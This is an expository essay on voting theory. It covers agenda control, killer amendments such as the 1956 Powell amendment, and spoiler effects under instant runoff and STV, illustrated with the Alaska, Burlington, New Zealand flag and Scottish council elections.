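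An unbeaten point exists only when some proposal is a median in every direction, so that no line through it has more than half the voters on one side. The median voter's ideal meets this condition on a single scale, but on two scales a point meets it only if there is an unlikely symmetry among the voters. The assumption about distance matters less. In *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, McKelvey (1979) replaced it with the much weaker assumptions that preferences vary continuously and that no two voters have preferences that coincide locally. He still found that a suitable agenda can generally reach almost any point, including points that everybody likes less than some alternative.

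The theorem guarantees that a path exists, but to lead the group along it, one person must know the members' preferences, make every proposal and stop the voting at the right moment. If any member of the club could move to restore the original 11 and 7, the motion would pass unanimously.

An agenda setter also has difficulty moving the outcome far from the centre. In *Limits on Agenda Control*, Feld, Grofman and Miller use the yolk, the smallest circle that touches or crosses every line with no more than half the voters on either side. A single majority vote can move the outcome at most one diameter farther from the yolk's centre. In the club's case the diameter is about 5.9, and the first budget lies almost exactly at the centre. If the yolk is small, an agenda setter therefore needs many carefully chosen votes to move a group to an extreme, while one vote may be enough to bring it back.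 Feld and colleagues conclude that plausible agendas will probably end in the central area.

### The flying club

Charles Plott and Michael Levine tried agenda control on a real group, a large flying club they belonged to. The club had to decide how many aircraft to keep and of which types. In *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978), Plott and Levine recount that the club had already narrowed hundreds of thousands of possible fleets to a few hundred, about which members still disagreed strongly. The club would choose by majority vote at a single meeting. Plott and Levine had their own views about the fleet and a chance to shape the agenda.

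A few hundred fleets were too many to compare in pairs in one evening, so Plott and Levine's agenda was a series of questions, each of which split the remaining fleets into two groups and eliminated one. To predict the answers, they needed a theory of how people choose between groups of options. A member might vote for the group containing their favourite, against the group containing the option they liked least, or for the group that looked better on average. They assumed a mixture of these habits, arranged the questions accordingly, and got the fleet they wanted.

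In the 100-voter example, such a question can make the Condorcet winner, C, lose even when voters are sincere and there is no cycle. Suppose the chair first asks whether to adopt the compromise C or to choose "one of the two clear positions", L or R. If everyone votes for the group containing their favourite, C loses by 74 to 26, and L then beats R by 52 to 48. But if everyone votes to avoid their last choice, C wins unanimously, because every ballot has either L or R at the bottom. And if voters realise that L will beat R, the first question becomes a choice between C and L, which C wins by 62 to 38. The trick depends on members not thinking about the second vote when they cast the first.

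One successful evening doesn't prove that the agenda caused the result, since nobody knows what the club would have chosen under a different one. Plott and Levine therefore ran laboratory experiments in which they paid each participant an amount that depended on the option the committee chose. This let them fix the preferences in advance and change only the agenda. Committees with the same preferences reached different decisions under different agendas. However, participants did not know one another's payments, so they could hardly work out where a first vote would lead, whereas friends on a small committee often can. Plott and Levine claimed only that control through the agenda alone appears possible "within a range of circumstances", and they did not yet know the limits of that range.

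Better-informed voters reduce the setter's control but do not eliminate it. *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* (1987) points out that the theory that strategic voting limits the setter's power assumes agendas that put options against one another in a fixed sequence, like the chair's in the cycle above. Congress and ordinary committees often use other arrangements, which give the setter more influence even when everyone votes strategically. Voters who look ahead can protect a Condorcet winner, but where there is none, the setter has more influence than the older theory allowed.

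### The Powell amendment

Riker's most famous example concerns a wrecking amendment, or "killer amendment", which causes the defeat of a bill that would otherwise have passed. In 1956 the US House of Representatives considered a bill to give states federal money for building schools. Adam Clayton Powell, a Black Democrat from New York, proposed an amendment to deny the money to states that defied the Supreme Court's rulings against segregation. The House adopted the amendment on 5 July by 225 to 192, according to Voteview's *84th Congress > House > Vote 122*, and then rejected the amended bill.

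In a simplified form of Riker's account, the House contained three groups, any two of which made a majority.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Democrats | Amended bill | Original bill | No bill |
| Southern Democrats | Original bill | No bill | Amended bill |
| Opponents of school aid, mostly Republicans | No bill | Amended bill | Original bill |

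A majority prefers the original bill to no bill, the amended bill to the original, and no bill to the amended bill. The House votes on the amendment first, so the amended bill replaces the original and then loses to no bill. The manoeuvre was familiar by 1963, when the Harvard Crimson, a student newspaper, published *Powell's Amendments*. The article describes how such an amendment made it impossible for Southerners to support a bill, and how conservative Republicans gladly voted for the amendment.

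The northern Democrats could have stopped this by voting against the amendment, and the original bill would then have passed. Finocchiaro and Jenkins, in *In Search of Killer Amendments in the Modern Congress*, explain that a bill's supporters can always defeat a killer amendment this way if they know one another's preferences. Riker therefore had to explain why the northern Democrats didn't. According to Mackie (2003), in *Democracy Defended*, Riker gave two versions of the story. In the earlier one, he left open whether the cycle was real or opponents of aid had only pretended to like the amendment. In the later one, he dropped the real cycle and held that northern members could not vote strategically because their constituents would not have understood.

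Mackie, a political theorist whose book is a long reply to Riker, points out that the same issues returned in 1957, and that the members who had failed to vote strategically against the desegregation amendment in 1956 now did so. The House rejected the amendment. Clarence Mitchell Papers' *Congressional Action on Civil Rights Legislation* records that the bill died anyway when members struck out its enacting clause. Constituents evidently did not make strategic voting impossible. The bill's second failure also makes it easier to doubt that the amendment alone caused its defeat in 1956.

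Keith Krehbiel and Douglas Rivers raised that doubt, then John Gilmour in 2001, and later Mackie. Riker assumed that most southern Democrats had supported the original bill, but the roll calls cannot confirm this because the House never voted on that bill by itself. If the bill had no majority to begin with, the amendment did not cause its defeat. However, Finocchiaro and Jenkins report that Evans and colleagues later found, in archives, the party's private counts of how its members intended to vote. Enough southern Democrats favoured the unamended bill, or leaned that way, for it to pass comfortably. These counts are the most direct evidence on whether the bill had a majority, and they make it likely that the Powell amendment did cause its defeat, even though Mackie's evidence undermines Riker's explanation of how it could.

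Such cases are rare, however. John Wilkerson examined 76 amendments that members of Congress had described as killers between 1993 and 1996, and could not attribute any bill's defeat to them. Finocchiaro and Jenkins searched House votes from 1953 to 2004. Of 134 measures that failed on a recorded final vote, only 26 had earlier been amended by a recorded vote. They then compared the coalitions on the two votes, since a real killer amendment should bring in a second issue and divide members differently. The Powell amendment fitted this pattern best, and after studying the other candidates they found four more that looked genuine. Their method misses bills that leaders kept off the floor for fear of a killer amendment, so five is probably an undercount of the tactic's successes.

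*Investigating the Incidence of Killer Amendments in Congress* (Jenkins and Munger, 2003) adds two successful killer amendments from the years after the Civil War to three that scholars already knew, including the Powell amendment. All five concerned race. When voters care about an issue and understand it immediately, a member of Congress may not dare to vote the "wrong" way for tactical reasons. A club whose members don't answer to anyone outside it should find it easier to vote such an amendment down.

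### Rules that restrain the agenda setter

Legislatures don't constantly reverse themselves, though we would expect them to if majorities could move policy anywhere. Kenneth Shepsle argued in 1979 that their rules account for much of this stability. Legislatures divide work among committees by jurisdiction and restrict which amendments members may offer. These rules can produce an outcome that no permitted proposal can beat, which he called a structure-induced equilibrium.

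The club with two budgets can do the same by voting on one budget at a time and banning packages. The middle figure is 11 for equipment and 4 for training. Once the club has adopted 11 and 4, no change to either figure alone can win a majority. Members 1 and 3 both prefer a package of 8 and 8, so it would win, but the rules keep it off the agenda.

Stability of this kind still leaves somebody with power. In *The Institutional Foundations of Committee Power*, Shepsle and Barry Weingast show that a congressional committee's rights to propose bills and to keep them from the floor are not enough to explain its power, because other members can amend its proposals or force a bill out of committee with a discharge petition. They trace the committee's real strength to the end of the process, when its members help to negotiate a final text between the two chambers and can still block changes they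 dislike. Riker's answer to the general argument was that groups choose their rules too, so people who keep losing under a rule will try to change it. That is true, but changing a rule usually takes longer than moving an amendment, and the existing rule still affects results in the meantime.

The default option, which takes effect if a proposal fails, can restrain or help the person making the proposal. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas and the Status Quo*, studied local spending votes in which an official makes a single proposal and voters accept or reject it. The law usually fixes the default, which may be last year's budget or nothing. Suppose the median voter wants to spend 100, judges amounts only by their distance from 100, and faces an official who wants to spend as much as possible. The official can get almost 110 if the default is 90,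 and almost 200 if it is zero, because the median voter would rather spend 199 than nothing.

### How much of the conclusion needs frequent cycles

That last example involves no cycle. The options lie on a line, and 100 would beat every other amount, but nobody is allowed to propose it. Keeping an option off the list is the simplest way to control a result, and it works under any counting method. The remedy is to let others add options, as Debian does, and to include a default that members can accept.

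Changing the result through the order of pairwise votes, McKelvey's paths or killer amendments does require cycles. *Riker and the Mathematician's Fallacy*, an essay on the blog Bet On It, criticizes Riker for treating what is possible as if it were real, and says later research has found political opinion to be roughly one-dimensional. Cycles have also been rare in American ranked-choice elections, but that evidence does not fully answer Riker, because ballots record preferences only among the options listed on them. His clever loser creates a cycle by introducing a new option, and past ballots cannot rule that out. Members of Congress had both the motive and the opportunity to do this, so the searches for killer amendments test this part of his argument more directly, and they found that such attempts seldom succeeded.

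Voting methods can pick different winners from the same ballots even when majority preferences don't form a cycle. This gives power to whoever chooses the method, rather than to whoever controls the options, but only if they can foresee the ballots. A group can remove most of that power by fixing its method before it knows the options.

Riker's claim that every outcome is meaningless goes further than any of this supports. It requires manipulation to be undetectable, but scholars debating the Powell amendment have used private vote counts and the record of the following year to detect it, or at least to argue about it productively. The claim also undermines his own proposal. If votes carry no information about what people want, neither does an election that removes a ruler, and officials have no reason to think that governing well will help them stay. A yes-or-no vote on keeping an official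 cannot cycle, but most elections choose the successor at the same time, often from more than two candidates. The threat of removal restrains officials only if bad rulers are more likely to lose than good ones, which requires votes to reflect voters' judgements at least roughly. Riker's case for constitutional limits needs only the weaker claim that some results misrepresent the voters and that nobody can be sure at the time which ones do.

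## The case for eliminating candidates one at a time

In American politics, instant runoff has the most organised support of any ranked method. FairVote, which campaigns for it, says in *Correcting the Spoiler Effect* that voters can support a favourite without fear of "swinging the election to their least favorite candidate". This is true only for some favourites, depending on how long they stay in the count.

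### What happens to supporters of weak candidates

Once the count eliminates an option, it continues exactly as if that option had never been on the ballot. The first option eliminated therefore cannot be a spoiler, nor can the first two or three together. Freeman, Brill and Conitzer (2014), in *On the Axiomatic Characterization of Runoff Voting Rules*, call this property independence of bottom alternatives. It lets a voter rank a minor candidate first without hurting their second choice. With three options, only the runner-up can be a spoiler, as R was in the 100-voter example.

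Instant runoff also rules out some bad winners. It never elects the option with the fewest first choices, as *Can ranked-choice voting elect the least popular candidate?* notes. Nor can it elect an option that loses to every rival head to head, because that option would lose the final round. And if more than half the voters rank the same group of options above all others, in any order, a member of that group wins. Those voters' ballots stay within the group as long as any member remains, so the last remaining member has a majority. Plurality provides only the first of these three guarantees.

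Eliminating candidates one at a time can still elect a weak candidate. In a 19-voter example from the same paper, six voters rank A, B, C, eight rank B, C, A, four rank C, A, B and one ranks C, B, A. C is eliminated first, and A then beats B by 10 to 9, although A has the most last places and the lowest Borda score.

### Why a lower ranking cannot hurt a higher one

An instant-runoff ballot counts for one option at a time, so a second choice has no effect until the first is eliminated and can neither hurt nor help it. Woodall (1994), in *Properties of Preferential Election Rules*, calls these properties later-no-harm and later-no-help, and reports that supporters of the single transferable vote usually think them very important. Voters have no reason to hide a second choice, and they gain nothing by burying a rival below a favourite that is still in the race. FairVote's *Single-winner Voting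 Method Comparison Chart* ranks later-no-harm second among its criteria, after resistance to spoilers.

The Borda count fails later-no-harm because the points a voter gives to a second choice can help that candidate beat the voter's first choice. Condorcet methods fail it too, as the following 15 ballots show.

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | X | – | – |
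| 3 | Y | – | – |
| 3 | Z | – | – |
| 2 | X | Z | Y |
| 2 | Y | X | Z |
| 2 | Z | Y | X |

If a ranked option counts as preferred to an unranked one, X beats Z, Z beats Y and Y beats X, each by 7 to 5. Suppose the method's rule for cycles gives X some chance of winning. If the three voters who named only X now add Y as their second choice, Y beats Z by 8 to 7 and still beats X by 7 to 5. Y is now the Condorcet winner, so X can no longer win, and X's supporters caused this by naming a second choice. The ballots are symmetrical, so the same can happen to Y or Z. Woodall (1996) uses a similar set of ballots in *Monotonicity and Single-Seat Election Rules* to prove that no Condorcet method can satisfy later-no-harm.

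Michael Dummett called later-no-harm "quite unreasonable" in a letter that Woodall quotes. One reason to agree is that a group looking for a compromise may need to let a widely shared second choice defeat several competing first choices, which later-no-harm can prevent.

However, Woodall proved that any method with both properties and the majority-group guarantee described above will sometimes make an option lose because some voters switched to ballots naming only that option. He was willing to give up later-no-harm, and devised a method without it that he preferred to instant runoff for filling a single seat.

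### Following clones through the count

A voting method is independent of clones if adding or removing a clone never changes whether one of the clones wins, or which other option wins if none of them does. Tideman proved that instant runoff has this property. His proof follows the clones' ballots through the eliminations in two counts of the same election, a full count with several clones and a reduced count with only one.

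At the start, a ballot belongs to one of the clones in the full count exactly when it belongs to the single clone in the reduced count. The clones' combined total therefore equals the single clone's total, and every other option has the same total in both counts. Now suppose the full count eliminates a clone while another remains. No voter ranks another option between the clones, so the eliminated clone's ballots all pass to the remaining clones, and the other options' totals do not change.

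Suppose instead that the full count eliminates an outsider. That outsider has fewer ballots than any clone, and so fewer than all the clones together. It therefore has the lowest total at the same stage of the reduced count and is eliminated there too. Once only one clone is left in the full count, it holds all the ballots that the clones shared, and the two counts are identical from then on. Tideman handles ties by following every possible way of breaking them.

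The proof depends on counting first choices. Freeman and colleagues show that the guarantee fails if each round instead scores options on a different scale of points for positions and eliminates the lowest. Tideman gives an example with 48 voters for the Coombs rule, which eliminates the option with the most last places. Without a clone, one option has 17 last places and is eliminated first. With a clone, nine of those 17 voters rank the clone last instead, and the original option wins.

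The proof also needs every voter to rank the clones next to each other. Delemazure shows that with four or more options, even a tiny share of voters who don't can break the guarantee. Here is one of his examples, with 101 voters, in which P and Q are near-clones.

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 24 | P, Q, S, T |
| 24 | Q, P, S, T |
| 24 | T, P, Q, S |
| 25 | S, T, P, Q |
| 2 | P, T, Q, S |
| 2 | Q, T, P, S |

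P and Q are near-twins, since only the four voters in the last two rows rank another candidate between them. T has the fewest first choices and is eliminated first, followed by S, and P then beats Q by 75 to 26. If Q is removed, two of Q's ballots go to T, which lifts T above S. S is then eliminated first, and T beats P by 51 to 50. Q is therefore a spoiler that helps its near-twin, P. If P is removed instead, T beats Q by the same score.

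The example needs several near-ties, and with real ballots, removing a near-clone is usually less likely to change the winner. In Delemazure's data from Scottish elections, skating competitions and group discussions, the closer two options came to being clones, the less likely it was that removing one changed the winner. He also proves a weaker guarantee for instant runoff with only three options. If at most a third of voters rank the third option between the two near-clones, then, barring ties, at least one of the near-clones can drop out without changing whether one of the pair wins. But this guarantee does not protect C from R in the 100-voter example.

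### New Zealand's two ferns

In late 2015, New Zealanders ranked five designs to choose a challenger to their national flag. Two of the designs showed the same white fern and red stars, and differed mainly in having black or red in the upper left. Before the vote, when the shortlist had only four flags, the statistician Thomas Lumley wrote in StatsChat's *Do preferential voting and similar flags interact badly?* (2015) that two such similar options would be a terrible idea under plurality but should do little harm under a ranked count.

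The totals below come from the Electoral Commission's *First Referendum on the New Zealand Flag* (2015).

| Design | First preferences | Second count | Third count | Final count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white and blue fern | 559,587 | 564,660 | 613,159 | 670,790 |
| Red, white and blue fern | 580,241 | 584,442 | 607,070 | 655,466 |
| Red Peak | 122,152 | 134,561 | 149,321 | – |
| Black and white fern | 78,925 | 98,595 | – | – |
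| Koru | 52,710 | – | – | – |
| Exhausted ballots | – | 11,357 | 24,065 | 67,359 |

The red fern led by 20,654 first preferences. The black fern overtook it when the black and white design was eliminated, because 48,499 of that design's ballots went to the black fern and 22,628 to the red fern. Of Red Peak's ballots, 57,631 then went to the black fern and 48,396 to the red fern, while 43,294 ranked neither. The black fern won by 15,324 votes. Plurality would have chosen the red fern on the same first preferences, as Herron (2016) points out in *New Zealand's Flag Referendum and Theories of Voting*, although people might have voted differently under that method.

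This was an easy test of whether the method protects against clones. The two ferns took 82 per cent of first preferences between them, so one of them would have won even with the vote split. If only one fern had been on the ballot, it would have needed less than a quarter of the other's first preferences to reach a majority. The transfers mattered because they let supporters of the three less popular designs help choose between the ferns.

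The ferns weren't exact clones either. Lumley noted that some people definitely wanted black on the flag and others definitely didn't. He added that if hardly anyone cared about the difference, it would have been better to shortlist one fern and give the other's place to a different design. A counting method can keep a duplicate from hurting the option it resembles, but the duplicate still takes up space on a short ballot. Here, a petition and a change in the law added Red Peak as a fifth option.

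The black fern then lost to the existing flag by 1,208,702 votes to 921,876, according to the Electoral Commission's *Second Referendum on the New Zealand Flag* (2016). Herron had warned before the vote that a defeat would not show that New Zealanders preferred the old flag to every alternative.

### Alaska's August 2022 election

Elimination works less well when a candidate has wide support but few first choices, like C in the 100-voter example. Critics call this a centre squeeze, because a candidate in the middle can lose first choices to both sides while remaining the second choice of both.

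The special election for Alaska's seat in the US House is the best-documented case. These are the ballots in Graham-Squire and McCune's table, with write-in candidates removed.

| Voters | First choice | Second choice |
|---|---|---|
| 27,070 | Begich | Palin |
| 15,478 | Begich | Peltola |
| 11,262 | Begich | – |
| 34,078 | Palin | Begich |
| 3,659 | Palin | Peltola |
| 21,237 | Palin | – |
| 47,407 | Peltola | Begich |
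| 4,647 | Peltola | Palin |
| 23,733 | Peltola | – |

Peltola had 75,799 first choices, Palin 58,974 and Begich 53,810. (Peltola's rows in the table add up to 12 fewer, which doesn't change any result here.) Begich was eliminated first. Palin gained 27,070 of his ballots and Peltola gained 15,478, which was not enough for Palin to overtake Peltola.

Begich beats Peltola by 87,888 to 79,446 when the two are compared on all the ballots. His total is his own 53,810 supporters plus the 34,078 Palin voters who ranked him second. Hers is the 75,787 voters in her rows plus the 3,659 Palin voters who ranked her second. Graham-Squire and McCune's text gives 93,052 to 79,558, but that does not follow from their table. *A Majority Rule Philosophy for Instant Runoff Voting* (Hyman, Otis and colleagues, 2023) gives 87,859 to 79,451, from a slightly different tally. Begich also beats Palin, by 101,217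 to 63,621.

A recount without Palin leaves only Begich and Peltola, so Begich wins by the same score as in their head-to-head comparison. Palin is therefore a spoiler. *Ranked Choice Voting And Condorcet Failure in the Alaska 2022 Special Election* (Clelland, 2023) describes Begich, who was eliminated before Palin and Peltola, as more broadly acceptable to the electorate than either of them.

Some Republicans complained instead that 60 per cent of voters had put a Republican first and still got a Democrat. The ballots do not support this as a complaint about Peltola's victory over Palin, because only 61,148 of the 112,784 voters who put a Republican first ranked the other Republican second. The two Republicans were far from clones, and no majority of voters ranked both above Peltola. Vanderklipp (2026), in *From Peltola to Begich, Ranked Choice Voting Delivered What Alaskans Wanted*, makes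 the same point about Begich's supporters, 29 per cent of whom ranked Peltola second. Vanderklipp, who works for a think tank that favours the method, concludes that voters can back a favourite without spoiling the election for their second favourite.

But that conclusion is wrong for the 34,078 voters who ranked Palin first and Begich second. Palin stayed in until the final round, after Begich had been eliminated, so their second choices never counted. If 2,583 of them had ranked Begich first, Palin would have been eliminated instead and Begich would have won. Graham-Squire and McCune find that Begich would also have won if 5,400 of these voters had stayed at home.

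Peltola could even have lost by gaining support. Suppose 6,000 of the voters who ranked only Palin had put Peltola first and Palin second. Palin would then have been eliminated first, and Begich would have beaten Peltola by 87,888 to 85,446.

### Burlington in 2009

Burlington, Vermont, had a similar result in its 2009 mayoral election. *The failure of Instant Runoff to accomplish the purpose* (Bristow-Johnson, 2023) takes the figures from the city's ballot files. With three candidates left, the Republican Kurt Wright had 3,294 votes, the Progressive Bob Kiss 2,981 and the Democrat Andy Montroll 2,554. Montroll was eliminated, and Kiss beat Wright by 4,313 to 4,061. On the same ballots, Montroll would have beaten Kiss head to head by 4,064 to 3,476 and Wright by 4,597 to 3,664.

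Wright was the spoiler. Of his supporters, 1,510 ranked Montroll second and Kiss below him, and if 371 of them had ranked Montroll first, Montroll would have won. They were conservatives in a liberal city, and instant runoff is supposed to free such voters from having to vote tactically.

The city repealed instant runoff in 2010 and went back to plurality, which did not solve this problem. Plurality among the last three candidates would have elected Wright, who loses to both of the others head to head. In 2021, Burlington voted to bring instant runoff back. In the same election, the mayor was re-elected under plurality with 43 per cent, less than one point ahead of the runner-up, while a third candidate took nearly 13 per cent.

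### Whether a winner needs first-choice support

Such cases have been rare, and defenders also argue that the results were right. They think a winner should be the first choice of a substantial number of voters. Suppose 49 voters rank L, C, R, another 49 rank R, C, L, and only two rank C first. C beats each rival by 51 to 49, but may do so because voters know too little about C to object. Under instant runoff, C can win only by persuading more voters to rank C first.

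Hyman and colleagues, two of whom work for FairVote, turn this idea into a criterion called core support. When they compare two candidates, they leave out voters who prefer a third candidate who finishes above the lower-placed of the two. For Peltola against Begich, they leave out everyone who put Palin first, and Peltola wins by 75,799 to 53,810. For Palin against Begich, they leave out Peltola's supporters, and Palin wins by 58,973 to 53,810. They include Begich's supporters when comparing Peltola and Palin, because Begich finished below both.

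Supporters of eliminating candidates one at a time justify it by freedom of association. Democrats normally have no vote in choosing a Republican nominee, so they argue that Peltola's supporters should not decide which Republican is stronger. Similarly, voters who oppose Donald Trump may want to choose between Peltola and Begich without interference from Palin's supporters. Begich's voters, by contrast, seemed more willing to accept another candidate, since 79 per cent ranked a second choice, compared with 64 per cent of Palin's voters and 69 per cent of Peltola's.

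The argument describes instant runoff accurately but does little to justify it. Hyman and colleagues prove that only instant runoff meets their criterion, but that is because the criterion restates the method. The order in which candidates finish determines whose ballots count in each comparison, and that order comes from the count itself. The comparison with primaries is also weak. A party may reasonably choose its nominee without outsiders, but a general election chooses one representative for everybody, including Palin's supporters.

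Instant runoff also doesn't require a winner to have any minimum share of first choices. Begich had 28.5 per cent of first choices and Palin had 31.3 per cent. If about 5,200 of Palin's supporters had stayed at home, Begich would have won with the same 53,810 first choices that supposedly made him too weak. Montroll had 29 per cent with three candidates left. Both men had far more support than the little-known compromise candidate with two votes out of 100. A group that worries about winners with so few first choices could set a minimum share.

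Bristow-Johnson replies to the defenders that votes should count equally, and that if more voters prefer Montroll to Kiss than the reverse, electing Kiss gives the smaller group's votes more weight. A rule against electing any candidate when more voters prefer another can't always be followed, because in a majority cycle it would bar every candidate from winning. But Burlington and Alaska had no cycle, so the rule could have been followed in both.

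Bristow-Johnson proposes a small change to instant-runoff voting. In each round, the two candidates with the fewest votes are compared head to head on all the ballots, and the loser is eliminated. A Condorcet winner beats every other candidate head to head, so they can never be eliminated this way. In Alaska, Begich would have beaten Palin in the first round and Peltola in the second.

The change sacrifices later-no-harm, as the Alaska ballots show. Begich beats Palin only because 47,407 of Peltola's voters ranked him second. If at least 37,597 of them had left their second choice blank, Palin would have eliminated Begich and then lost to Peltola. So Peltola's supporters would have had a reason to withhold their second choices, though about four in five of these voters would have had to do so.

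Incomplete ballots can reduce the benefit of switching from instant runoff to a Condorcet method, even when nobody leaves them incomplete for tactical reasons. *Candidate Moderation Under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting* (McCune, Jones and colleagues, 2026) re-examines simulations by Atkinson, Foley and Ganz based on a survey of more than 50,000 Americans. In the original simulations, every voter ranked all four candidates, and Condorcet methods elected candidates much closer to the median voter than instant runoff did. When McCune and colleagues allowed for more realistic behaviour, including voters who rank only some of the candidates, the difference largely disappeared. A centre candidate gains nothing from second choices that voters leave off their ballots, though in Alaska and Burlington enough voters included them to make Begich and Montroll the Condorcet winners.

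## Extra candidates when several seats are filled by STV

The single transferable vote (STV) fills several seats using the same eliminations that instant runoff uses to fill one, and also transfers votes from candidates who have more than they need to win. It is designed for proportional representation, in which each sizeable group of voters wins roughly its share of the seats. Scotland has elected its local councils this way since 2007. The transfers from winners give losing candidates new ways to affect the result, and whether a candidate with 17 first choices runs can determine who gets the last seat.

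### Quotas and surpluses

A candidate wins a seat by reaching a quota. For n valid ballots and k seats, the Droop quota is ⌊n/(k + 1)⌋ + 1, where the brackets mean rounding down. This is the smallest whole number of votes that k + 1 candidates cannot all reach. With one seat, the quota is a bare majority, and STV becomes instant runoff.

The Electoral Management Board for Scotland's *Scottish Local Government Elections Single Transferable Vote (STV) Factsheet* gives an example with 2,888 valid ballots and three seats, which makes the quota 723. A candidate with 998 first choices wins a seat and has a surplus of 275. Every one of the candidate's ballots that names another available candidate then transfers at a reduced value of 275/998, or 0.27555 of a vote, so there is no need to pick out 275 ballots to move. If nobody has a surplus left to transfer, the count eliminates a candidate, as instant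 runoff does, and transfers that candidate's ballots at their current value. The count stops when the seats are full, or when only as many candidates remain as there are seats left.

Under the Scottish rules, the quota never changes, each winner's surplus is transferred only once, and ballots skip anyone who has already won. Brian Meek proposed a version, practical only with a computer, that changes all three rules. *Strategic Voting Axioms for Multiwinner Elections* (2026) gives its quota as (n − excess)/(k + 1), where the excess is the number of votes that have run out of candidates. Winners continue to receive ballots, but keep only the fraction of each that they need to stay at the quota. As the quota falls, they pass on more. Some local elections in New Zealand use this version.

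### A spoiler that works only through the quota

Here are 324 ballots for two seats, adapted from an example of Woodall's.

| Voters | First choice | Second choice |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | A | B |
| 90 | A | C |
| 59 | B | D |
| 51 | C | B |
| 70 | D | – |
| 24 | E | – |

Suppose first that E does not run and E's 24 supporters do not vote. With 300 ballots the quota is 101, so A wins a seat with a surplus of 19 votes. A quarter of the surplus goes to B, who then has 63.75 votes, and the rest goes to C, who then has 65.25. B now has the fewest votes and is eliminated. Transfers from B raise D from 70 votes to 129, and D wins the second seat.

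If E runs, there are 324 ballots and the quota rises to 109. A's surplus is now only 11, which leaves B with 61.75 votes and C with 59.25. E is eliminated first, then C instead of B. C's supporters rank B next, and B takes the second seat with 112.75 votes.

E is therefore a spoiler, although E's supporters ranked nobody else and no other ballot changed. Under instant runoff, eliminating E would have erased E's effect on the count. Under the Scottish rules, however, the quota stays at 109 after E is eliminated, so A keeps eight votes that would otherwise have transferred to other candidates. Meek's version lowers the quota to 100 once E's ballots have no remaining choices. A's surplus then grows to 20, which lifts C above B, and D wins whether or not E runs.

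### Edinburgh's Inverleith ward in 2022

In 2022, ten candidates competed for four seats in Edinburgh's Ward 5, Inverleith. There were 13,416 valid ballots, so the quota was 2,684. Hal Osler, a Liberal Democrat, won a seat immediately with a surplus of 433 votes, most of which went to the party's other candidate, Malcolm Wood. Four minor candidates were then eliminated. City of Edinburgh Council's *Candidate Votes Per Stage Report* (2022) gives the following totals for the remaining five.

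| Candidate | First choices | After four eliminations | After Munro-Brian's elimination | After Nicolson's surplus | After Mitchell's surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nicolson (Scottish National Party) | 2,641 | 2,683.4 | 2,936.8 | 2,684.0 | 2,684.0 |
| Mitchell (Conservative) | 1,836 | 2,643.6 | 2,767.6 | 2,767.6 | 2,684.0 |
| Bandel (Green) | 1,714 | 1,767.8 | 2,221.6 | 2,379.8 | 2,383.7 |
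| Wood (Liberal Democrat) | 1,405 | 1,765.1 | 2,275.5 | 2,303.0 | 2,337.8 |
| Munro-Brian (Labour) | 1,684 | 1,755.3 | – | – | – |

After the four eliminations, Nicolson was 0.61 of a vote short of the quota. Because Nicolson had not yet won, 253 votes passed from Munro-Brian to Nicolson at the next stage, creating a surplus of about the same size. The count took this surplus from all of Nicolson's ballots, and most of those voters liked the Greens far better than the Liberal Democrats. Bandel received 158 votes from it and Wood received 27. Wood had been 54 votes ahead of Bandel but finished 46 behind, so Bandel took the last seat.

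In the November 2026 version of *The Spoiler Effect in Multiwinner Ranked-Choice Elections*, Brubach, Jones, McCune and Wilson recount these ballots with one loser removed at a time. Without Stuart Herring, the second Conservative, 34 ballots that ranked nobody else disappear and the quota falls to 2,677. Nicolson now reaches the quota before Munro-Brian is eliminated, with about one vote to spare. Munro-Brian's ballots then skip Nicolson and split almost equally between their next available choices, Bandel and Wood. Wood beats Bandel for the last seat by 2,382.5 to 2,336.0.

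Even Stephen McNamara, whom only 17 voters ranked first, is a spoiler. City of Edinburgh Council's *Transfers Report* (2022) records that nine of those ballots could not be transferred after his elimination. If all nine named only McNamara, removing him also removes those ballots and lowers the quota to 2,682. Losing even two ballots would lower it to 2,683. Both quotas are below the total with which Nicolson fell short.

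All six losers in this election are spoilers, because removing any one of them changes who wins Bandel's seat. Wood wins it if any of the other five is removed. If Wood is removed, Munro-Brian wins it, because the votes of 1,330 of Wood's 1,405 supporters then go to Osler. Osler's surplus grows from 433 votes to 1,766, and 348 of those votes go to Munro-Brian and 265 to Bandel. That transfer puts Munro-Brian ahead of Bandel, and Munro-Brian stays ahead.

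The timing of a transfer can affect who wins even when the list of candidates doesn't change. *Graph-Based Audits for Meek Single Transferable Vote Elections* (2026) describes a three-seat Scottish election with 3,689 voters in which the candidate Lumsden lost by 14.19 votes. Lumsden would have won if one particular supporter had stayed at home. The order of eliminations would have changed, and 39.51 votes that dropped out of the real count could then have reached Lumsden and a party colleague.

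### Spoilers in 999 Scottish elections

Inverleith is an extreme case. Brubach and colleagues started with ballots from 1,128 Scottish elections between 2007 and 2022. They excluded single-seat elections and those with only one loser, where removing that loser would leave just enough candidates to fill the seats. The remaining 999 elections had 3,473 seats and 4,006 losing candidates. For each voting method, they deleted one loser at a time, moved up the choices ranked below that candidate, and recounted the ballots.

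| Method | How it fills k seats | Elections with a spoiler |
|---|---|---|
| Condorcet committee | Elects k candidates who each beat every outsider head to head, if such a group exists | 4 |
| Elimination only | Eliminates the candidate with the fewest votes until k remain | 6 |
| Meek STV | Recalculates the quota during the count | 24 |
| Borda, strict | Elects the k highest scores, with no points for unranked candidates | 44 |
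| Scottish STV | Keeps the quota fixed | 49 |
| Single non-transferable vote | Elects the k candidates with the most first choices | 105 |
| Borda, generous | Gives every unranked candidate the points for the next open place | 165 |

Under Scottish STV, about one election in twenty had a spoiler, meaning a loser whose removal would change who won. There were 66 spoilers, and removing any one of them replaced just one winner. Of all the winners, 49, or 1.4 per cent, would have lost their seats if a particular loser had not run. The candidate with the fewest first choices was a spoiler in nine elections under Scottish STV and in one under Meek's version.

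Brubach and colleagues conclude that both forms of STV have fewer spoilers than every other method they tested, except the Condorcet committee and elimination only. That is true of Meek's version, but the strict Borda count had spoilers in five fewer elections than Scottish STV. The gap between the two Borda counts is much larger, which suggests that a group using points should choose carefully how to score incomplete ballots.

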